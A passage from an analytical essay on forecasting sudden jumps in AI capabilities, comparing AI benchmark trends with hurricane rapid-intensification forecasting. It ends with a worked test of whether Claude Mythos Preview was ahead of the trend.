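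The GPT-3 evidence is limited, however, because Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so we can't tell from the results whether the change between those two sizes was gradual.

Scoring may also exaggerate a jump without creating all of it. If each of the three digits in the answers to the three-digit sums has the same independent chance of being right, overall scores of 8% and 80% imply success rates per digit of about 43% and 93%. That is still a big improvement from one model size to the next.

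### When every step has to succeed

All-or-nothing scoring has a much stronger effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has the same chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
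| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% adds about 7 percentage points to the success rate for the whole task. Raising each step's rate from 95% to 99%, a smaller improvement, adds about 53 points.

This model's performance on individual steps improved gradually. But for a user who needs the whole task done, the tool almost never works and then, perhaps one or two models later, usually does. How much this difference matters depends on how useful imperfect work is. An editor can use a draft with several mistakes, but a mathematical proof with one false step is invalid. For tasks like the proof, the sharp rise matters just as much even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause.

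Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures each jump could predict roughly when the athlete will succeed. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the number of steps in a task and the trend in success per step could predict when success on the whole task would rise sharply. The post's main objection is that people often can't break a real task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it.

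This kind of AI jump is less like rapid intensification than it seems, because rapid intensification is a jump in wind speed itself, which is a continuous measure. The 50-step task is more like a storm surge approaching a sea wall. The water rises gradually, but the street behind the wall stays dry until the water reaches the top. Forecasting the flood requires good measurements of the water level and the wall's height, and for many AI tasks forecasters have no equivalent of either.

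Real tasks also depart from the assumptions behind the table. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table suggests. Errors may be concentrated in certain tasks. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 80% of the steps right on the rest, it averages 90% per step but completes about 50% of the tasks instead of 0.5%. METR found that GPT-5 either consistently succeeded or consistently failed on most two-hour tasks, which suggests that such concentration is common.

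Some abilities may have a threshold that doesn't come from how they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that true thresholds can exist, but the task is artificial, so it gives little idea of how many useful abilities have them.

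### Why forecasts of single abilities still fail

A later paper with the same lead author found that smoother scores alone do not solve the problem, because all-or-nothing scoring is not the only obstacle. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question separately through the calculations that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

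For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. A multiple-choice score must also compare that probability with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer. After this comparison was included, only about 40% of the questions still had so strong a correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

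The cause was probability moving among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses incorrectly. The correct answer has the same probability in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability isn't enough to predict whether the model will choose correctly. These shifts also don't cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on whether a particular wrong answer was close to becoming more probable than the right one.

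Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. This score had made some apparent jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it did not restore the lost predictability. A task's curve can be smooth and still be hard to forecast if nobody knows its shape in advance.

This failure comes from missing knowledge, in the sense used earlier for hurricanes. Forecasters could try to fit a separate trend to the probability of each wrong answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence that this might work. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

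In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that performance closely followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). Of the other 28 (61%), some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, some were very noisy or had no trend, and some improved suddenly, so sudden jumps account for only part of the irregularity. Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of benchmarks.

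Trends could also change with the details of the experiment. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on a dataset called C4, models trained on another dataset, RedPajama, appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two studies had both used, and showed three whose trends differed noticeably between the studies. On one, performance rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second.

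Some of this irregularity may be temporary. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they expect that better techniques could make such forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing scores carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. It also cites a more hopeful finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have matching abilities when their loss is the same, even if their size and architecture differ. This helps a developer who keeps the data fixed while testing small models, but it is less useful to an outsider comparing models from companies that keep their data secret.

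### Training the same model many times

A different source of error would remain even if forecasters had the right scores and fixed data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The seed determines chance features of training, such as a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

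In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, apart from one abrupt change when the network went from two layers to three. But the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably get the most common result each time, and so would see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had been rising gradually.

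Zhao and colleagues then tested language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training them from scratch hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so they randomized the last attention layer and the output layer and trained each model further with 80 different seeds. The new training data were mostly news, with 10% drawn from MMLU. The smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the larger models did about as well as guessing or better.

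The models still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create the split. Yet the models' training losses formed a single smooth peak. These results contradict the views that better measures will make all apparent jumps disappear and that an ability always arrives at a particular model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also lists such splits among the jumps that remain under continuous measures.

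This is the closest match so far between AI and hurricane intensity. As in the simulations of Hurricane Gonzalo, small initial differences lead to very different outcomes, so a forecaster can do better by estimating the chance of each outcome than by predicting the point at which the change will occur.

It is uncertain how much random seeds matter for the largest models. The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the low-scoring group had failed to learn the format of multiple-choice answers, which is simpler than learning the subject. The consistent results of the 1.5-billion-parameter models suggest that chance matters mainly near the point where a skill first becomes learnable. But a frontier model usually has some skills near that point, and no developer can afford to train it 80 times to identify them.

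### Gradual gains across thousands of tasks

Although single abilities are this irregular, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) found mostly steady gains on work tasks. The paper contrasts two ways AI could take over work. In a "crashing wave", a better model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. In a "rising tide", it improves by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

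The researchers selected tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote specific examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

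Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve relating success to the time a person would need:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* × log₁₀(task duration))))

The slope, *β*, distinguishes the two patterns. A strongly negative *β* means that the success rate falls sharply as tasks get longer, so progress comes as a crashing wave. They estimated *β* at −0.27. At that slope, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length succeeds on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Using data from Kwa and colleagues' study of time horizons, they got −1.08, which would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length.

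They tested several explanations for the difference. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the workers' estimates of task duration would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think the type of task is a more likely explanation, because METR's software and research tasks more often have a definite right answer.

Their theory of the slope extends the 50-step example. A model's breaking point is the number of dependent steps it can take before making a fatal mistake, and it succeeds if the task requires no more than that. The slope equals −*γ*/*σ*, where *γ* is how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with a task's duration, and *σ* is how much the breaking point varies. The curve will be flat if long office tasks don't have many more dependent steps than short ones, or if the breaking point varies so much that a task's length is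 a poor guide to whether the model will fail.

Newer models improved quickly and by similar amounts at all task lengths. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this projection an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

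The same data imply that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with roughly 207 days (6.8 months) in Kwa and colleagues' study. Mertens and colleagues warn against relying on the 2.7-month figure. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a tiny rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length, so the doubling time can be very short even if models have hardly improved. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

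The study is good evidence against sudden gains across whole categories of office work in that period. Newer models brought broadly similar improvements in nearly every group of occupations, although success rates ranged from about 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair. But the tasks were self-contained, with answers limited to 700 words. They excluded work that requires a model to operate software or deal with people over many exchanges, so the results can't show whether abilities such as breaking into computer systems arrive gradually.

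An average over thousands of tasks can also rise steadily even if performance on every task jumps. For example, if models either always fail or always complete each of 100 tasks, and each new model masters three more, the average rises by three percentage points per model. Mertens and colleagues can't rule out jumps on individual tasks, because they have only about nine ratings per task, spread over models of different sizes and ages. To detect a jump in one ability, researchers would need to test it on successive models, with enough attempts on each to distinguish a real change from chance.

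## Deciding what counts as a jump and what to measure it against

Researchers would have to decide how large a change in an ability counts as a jump, and what to compare it with, even if they could measure every change accurately. Hurricane researchers have used the same threshold for more than twenty years, but people who study AI haven't agreed on a threshold or a scale.

### Where the 30-knot threshold comes from

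In 2003, John Kaplan and Mark DeMaria of NOAA set the threshold at a gain of 30 knots in 24 hours. This was the 95th percentile of 24-hour intensity changes in Atlantic storms from 1989 to 2000, meaning that only about 5% of the changes were at least that large. They left out changes over land, where a storm weakens because it loses its supply of heat. Kaplan, DeMaria and Knaff repeated the analysis with data up to 2006 in *A Revised Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Index* (2010).

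A gain of 30 knots is the same increase in wind for any storm in any decade. The 24-hour limit separates a storm that gains 30 knots overnight from one that takes four days. Because Kaplan and DeMaria chose a high percentile, the events are unusual but still common enough to study. There were 266 Atlantic cases from 1989 to 2006, although many overlap because a new 24-hour period begins every six hours.

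The 30-knot threshold has no special physical significance. In the same data, 192 cases gained 25 to 30 knots, 125 gained 30 to 35, and 54 gained 35 to 40. The numbers decline with no gap between ordinary storms and rapidly strengthening ones. The time period is also a choice, and McFarquhar and Silver (2014), in *Shorter Time Scale Definitions for the Rapid Intensification of Tropical Cyclones*, examined periods shorter than a day. They also mention defining rapid intensification by a fall in central pressure of 42 millibars in 24 hours.

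A fixed number of knots doesn't stay at a fixed percentile, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they added more years and a second ocean:

| Gain in 24 hours | Percentile in the Atlantic | Percentile in the eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 90th | 88th |
| 30 knots | 94th | 92nd |
| 35 knots | 97th | 94th |

It is better to use a percentile once to choose a sensible threshold, and then keep that threshold fixed. If researchers had recalculated the threshold every few years to keep it at the 95th percentile, 5% of changes would always count as rapid, and nobody could discover that rapid intensification had become more common.

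The percentile also depends on which cases are in the sample. Atlantic storms often reach land or turn into ordinary mid-latitude storms before weakening over tropical water, so the record contains relatively few falls in intensity. Kaplan and colleagues note that a more complete record would have put 30 knots at an even higher percentile.

The threshold affects which storms seem most prone to rapid intensification. With a threshold of 25 or 30 knots, the largest group of Atlantic cases started as weak tropical storms with winds of 35 to 40 knots, but with a threshold of 35 knots, the largest group started at about hurricane strength, with winds of 65 to 70 knots. Kaplan and colleagues therefore built a separate probability forecast for each of the three thresholds.

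### What the 2025 season shows about baselines

Judging how well forecasters did requires a baseline as well as a threshold that defines the event. In the Atlantic in 2025, official intensity errors at five days grew by half, but skill still rose. Cangialosi and colleagues report a similar pattern at most of the longer lead times. The table compares 2025 with the average of 2020 to 2024.

| Lead time (hours) | Change in official error | Change in baseline's error | Skill, 2020–24 | Skill, 2025 |
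|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | +26% | +25% | 31% | 31% |
| 48 | +37% | +40% | 39% | 41% |
| 60 | +44% | +58% | 41% | 47% |
| 72 | +45% | +65% | 43% | 50% |
| 96 | +41% | +65% | 42% | 51% |
| 120 | +50% | +90% | 32% | 46% |

The baseline did badly because 2025 was an unusual year, with three category 5 storms and 23 episodes of rapid intensification. Those episodes accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that skill still stayed near its all-time high.

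A target stated in knots doesn't account for how hard a year's storms are to forecast. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's 48-hour Atlantic intensity forecasts had an average error of 13.7 knots, missing the government performance target of 10 knots. In the eastern Pacific the same year, its 48-hour error was the lowest on record, 22% below the five-year average. But the baseline's error there was also 19% lower, and skill relative to that baseline rose only from 33% to 35%, so most of the improvement came from easier storms.

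How skilful a forecast looks also depends on how good the baseline is. The critics mentioned in the introduction wanted to replace the simple baseline with a consensus of several computer models. For a matched set of Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the official day-ahead error was 9.3 knots, compared with 13.7 for the simple baseline and 9.6 for one consensus. The official forecasts therefore have a skill of 32% against the simple baseline and 3% against the consensus. The 32% measures how much the whole forecasting system improves on a forecast made from past averages and the current trend, while the 3% measures how much human forecasters add to their models.

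In 2006 the agency made the baseline harder to beat by starting to use a version that weakens storms over land. This reduced the baseline's Atlantic errors by about 5% to 15% at lead times up to 72 hours. The change seems fair, because forecasters shouldn't get credit for knowing that hurricanes weaken over land. Cangialosi and colleagues also value baselines that need no operational data, because researchers can run them on old storms and compare forecasts made decades apart.

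### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a definition that works for any technology with a measurable trend. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above what people would have expected from extending its past trend. Its size is the number of extra years that the old trend would have needed to get there:

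size in years = gain / past gain per year − years since the previous data point

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example. A measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. Whether a discontinuity meets that standard is a subjective judgement.

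The group examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one that was both large and robust in 12 (32%). On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet entered in 2012, but the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

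AI Impacts treats a measure's first rise from zero separately, because when there has been no earlier progress, any gain equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. This leaves a serious gap for anyone interested in new AI abilities, since many of them start from a score of about zero.

Changing the baseline can make jumps disappear. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 11 discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of the British navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and 6 in their weight, when it assumed linear or exponential growth. It found none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a certain date. The SS Great Eastern, a passenger ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.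 But the hyperbola would have forecast ship size very badly. It implied that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s, whereas the paper reports that it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of curve. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a discontinuity of about 350 years in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Between 1903 and 1976, the flight speed record had only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster for years, but this had no effect on the transatlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross. This is like the rising water and the sea wall described earlier. She thinks people following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a similar jump later, when missiles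 first became able to cross the ocean.

Some of the jumps were the start of a faster trend. In 1987 researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, which put the record temperature 140 years ahead of its trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. Anyone who treated the discovery as a one-off would have underestimated the next several records. Kwa and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when o3 landed above their trend line, because it could have been a one-off or the start of faster progress.

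### How solid is the scale for AI?

To calculate years of progress for AI in general, we need a scale that covers many years, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious candidate. Turning around the formula given in the introduction shows how a benchmark score becomes a position on the scale:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 88% on a benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and model B scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below. A is therefore 3 units more capable than B. On a harder benchmark, A scores 50% and a newer model C scores 73%, so C is 1 unit above A. That puts C 4 units above B, although B and C never took the same test.

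Real scores never fit together this neatly, so researchers look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

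The ranges are wide enough to matter when two models have similar scores. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3, released about two weeks later, at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The best estimate is a gain of 2.4 points, but the intervals overlap, so the true gain could have been much smaller.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but 10 points on the index may not always represent the same improvement. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and other curves fit the scores about as well. The procedure also assumes that this curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, we can use the scores to rank models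 but not to measure how much better one is than another.

Time horizons have the same problem. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is one of many steps.

Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, so a claim that AI progress is gradually accelerating depends heavily on the scale. Such stretching can't create a sharp bend at a particular date, so a sudden bend needs another explanation, though that could still be a measurement error. Benchmark designers choose questions that separate the models available at the time, and Lewis suspects that this could have produced the apparent speed-up of 2024 in both the index and time horizons.

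### Did AI progress speed up?

The most careful test of that speed-up so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath
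- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In order of how fast they imply that progress will become, they were:

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
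| Line with a possible bend | A constant gain that may change once, at a date estimated from the data |
| Log-augmented line | Gains that grow slowly |
| Quadratic | A yearly gain that rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | Gains that grow as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | A yearly gain that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite capability at a finite date |

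Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, as the ships showed. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to the data up to a certain date, such as June 2024 for the capabilities index, and measured how far the curve missed the later results. Then it added one more data point and repeated the process until the data ran out. This expanding-window test imitates forecasting at each date with only the data available by then. The main score was the root mean square error over the next six months. It squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count heavily.

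Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the capabilities index, time horizons and mathematics had sped up, compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Using separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best overall on these three measures. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. So 2024 seems to have brought both a one-off rise and a steeper trend. In a later update, Epoch AI put the index's rise at 14 points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for other models.

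Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate. To identify these near-ties, they removed one data point at a time, or a tenth of the data in some versions, and checked whether the ranking changed. They describe this as an approximate method rather than a formal statistical test. The choice between near-tied curves has little effect on a six-month forecast but a large effect over several years, because a straight line and a hyperbola eventually give very different forecasts.

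Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on this kind of work in recent training. But the data included only about a year of pre-reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for correct answers). Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The three measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The capabilities index includes FrontierMath, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI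 Benchmarks* found that a straight-line relationship with the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

The success of the reasoning split also doesn't prove that written reasoning caused the change. At about the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

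An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change differently. It fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities index and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. For time horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October. The April date may be too early because the fitted line was continuous. If the index rose suddenly and then kept climbing at a steeper slope, a continuous line could reach the higher level only by bending before the sudden rise.

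Thresholds can also produce false alarms and misses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposed an automatic test that flags an acceleration when the slope at least doubles. In simulations with moderate noise, the test detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. On the real data, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, so the test narrowly missed an acceleration that later work supported.

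### What to write down in advance

There are many reasonable ways to define a jump and choose a baseline, so someone who decides after seeing a new model can often make it look either ordinary or astonishing. Forecasters can prevent this by recording their choices beforehand.

Forecasters should first record which measure they are using, including its version. The procedure behind the capabilities index estimates everything together, so adding new benchmarks can shift the scores of old models. A forecaster interested in a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, should also record a measure of that ability, since a general index could miss a jump in it.

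The measurement period needs more care for AI than for storms. Meteorologists record a storm's wind every six hours, but AI companies release models on no fixed schedule. If a company divides one large improvement among five releases, each gain will look small. Epoch AI dealt with this by preparing its data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all of them. One was to draw straight lines between successive record-holders and read off a value for each day. This works well for studying the past, but a forecaster can't use it for the present, because the line depends on a model that hasn't come out yet. A forecaster can instead carry the current record forward until a new model beats it, then calculate the gain over a fixed period, such as six months.

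AI forecasters can't set a threshold the way Kaplan and DeMaria did, at the top 5% of thousands of past changes. If a forecaster has only 20 changes, the top 5% is a single case. AI Impacts' thresholds aren't much use over short periods either. Ten years of progress at 14 points a year would be 140 points on the capabilities index, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A better approach might be to run the baseline on past data, measure its usual error, and set the threshold well beyond that. Recording two or three thresholds, as the hurricane researchers did, would make the result less dependent on any one of them.

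The choice of baseline may have the largest effect on what counts as a jump. Suppose a new model beats a six-month-old record by 7 points. Against the older trend of 6 points a year, that is 14 months of progress in 6 months, so the model is 8 months ahead. Against the newer trend of 14 points a year, it is on schedule. The newer trend is clearly the fairer baseline today, for the same reason that the hurricane baseline now includes weakening over land, but nobody could have used it in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that a straight line drawn then would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. A forecaster who gives each new type of model its own trend line after the event will never record a jump, so forecasters also need to set the rule for starting a new line beforehand.

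Finally, forecasters have to decide whether to date a model by its release or by the end of its training. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives a higher benchmark trend than the company's own published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to a summary by the website Globaia. Outsiders usually know only the release date, and the choice of date could affect whether a model such as Claude Mythos Preview counts as a jump. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months before releasing it, progress measured by release dates will seem to stall and then leap, even if training advanced at a constant rate. The release date is better for forecasting what the public will be able to use, while the date the model first had the ability is the one that matters for deciding when a company needs safeguards against its own model.

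## A worked test: was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. Some commentators concluded that AI progress was speeding up, while others saw a strong model that had arrived roughly on schedule. Both sides had data to support their view, and much of their disagreement came from comparing the model with different baselines.

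### Stating the test

AI Impacts' way of measuring a discontinuity also works in months. The forecaster fits a straight line to the models that set records before the new one, then compares the new model with the line on the day it came out:

months ahead = 12 × (score − value of the line that day) / points the line gains per year

Suppose a model counts as a jump if it is at least three months ahead of the trend and the plausible range for its lead lies entirely above zero, and as a large jump if it is at least six months ahead. Fitting the trend line requires about a year of earlier results that aren't all close to zero. Anyone choosing these thresholds now already knows the results, so applying them to Mythos Preview illustrates the method but doesn't test it fairly.

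### Five months above the line

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the Mythos Preview system card (the technical report published with the model), this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line to eight record-setting Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

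12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months ahead

To estimate the uncertainty in a score, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The June system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. An interval of that width around the 5.8 points gives a lead of very roughly 3 to 9 months. Mythos Preview therefore counts as a jump, but its best estimate falls short of a large one. The true range is wider than 3 to 9 months, because that range doesn't include the uncertainty in a line based on only eight models.

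The interval is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Outsiders can't try other selections because they can't see most of the tests.

### Why the slope ratio varies so much

The Mythos Preview system card reported the change as a slope ratio. Anthropic chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

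Both ratios can come from the same single step upward, which looks steeper when it is spread over less time. Suppose earlier models lay exactly on a line rising by 13.6 points a year, and a new model lands 5.8 points above it:

| Period measured | Expected gain | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

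Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the ratio of 4.28 is based on a short period with one new model at the end. Reading it as the speed of future progress would be a mistake. The number of months ahead is a better measure of a single model because it doesn't depend on the length of the period the forecaster looks at.

One outside analyst multiplied 4.28 by those two months and concluded that Mythos Preview represented about 8.6 months of progress. Most of the difference between this figure and 5.1 months arises because the 8.6 months include the two months of progress that the old trend would have produced anyway. Without them, the model was about 6.6 months ahead. The analyst also read the two models' scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 and 161, which imply roughly six months of progress, or four months ahead. All of these estimates would count as a jump under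 the test, but only one would count as a large jump.

### Comparison with other companies' models

A trend line through Claude models can show that Anthropic sped up, but not that AI in general did. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's models had been behind on the capabilities index, so the company may simply have caught up.

*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis published about a month after the announcement, used Epoch AI's public code to estimate how Mythos Preview would score on the original index. Using only benchmarks that Epoch AI includes, it put the model at 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend across all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming benchmark with a better one, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few others raised the lead to two months, with a range of 0.3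 to 4.5. Neither estimate reaches three months, so Mythos Preview was not a jump on this baseline.

Even these small leads may be too large. The analysis dated the other models by their general release, but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement because the public couldn't use it yet. Using a later, fairer date would shorten the lead by the same number of months.

The model's estimated score also depends on which tests are included. Leaving out SWE-bench Pro lowers it by 0.9 points. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had long done better on programming, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores suggested. An index with many programming tests would therefore favour Claude models. That alone wouldn't create a jump within the Claude line, because it would raise earlier models' scores too, but it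 could make Anthropic look further ahead of its competitors.

On several individual benchmarks, Mythos Preview was close to the trend. It was about on schedule on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and about 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It was about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, although it may have memorized some of the solutions.

The largest apparent lead, ten months, came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the analysis had replaced. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of its problems were faulty, many seriously enough to make a correct solution fail. The best scores had hardly changed for nearly a year, so the trend line was almost flat, and even a modest gain would have looked like many months of progress. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. *How good is Mythos?* suggests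 memorization as the explanation, but Anthropic says that memorization was not the main reason for the improvement. In either case, the ten months are poor evidence of a jump in programming ability.

### The disagreement over cybersecurity

Anthropic emphasized the model's cybersecurity abilities, where the estimates differ most. *How good is Mythos?* combined the available cyber tests and found a lead of only about three weeks, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead.

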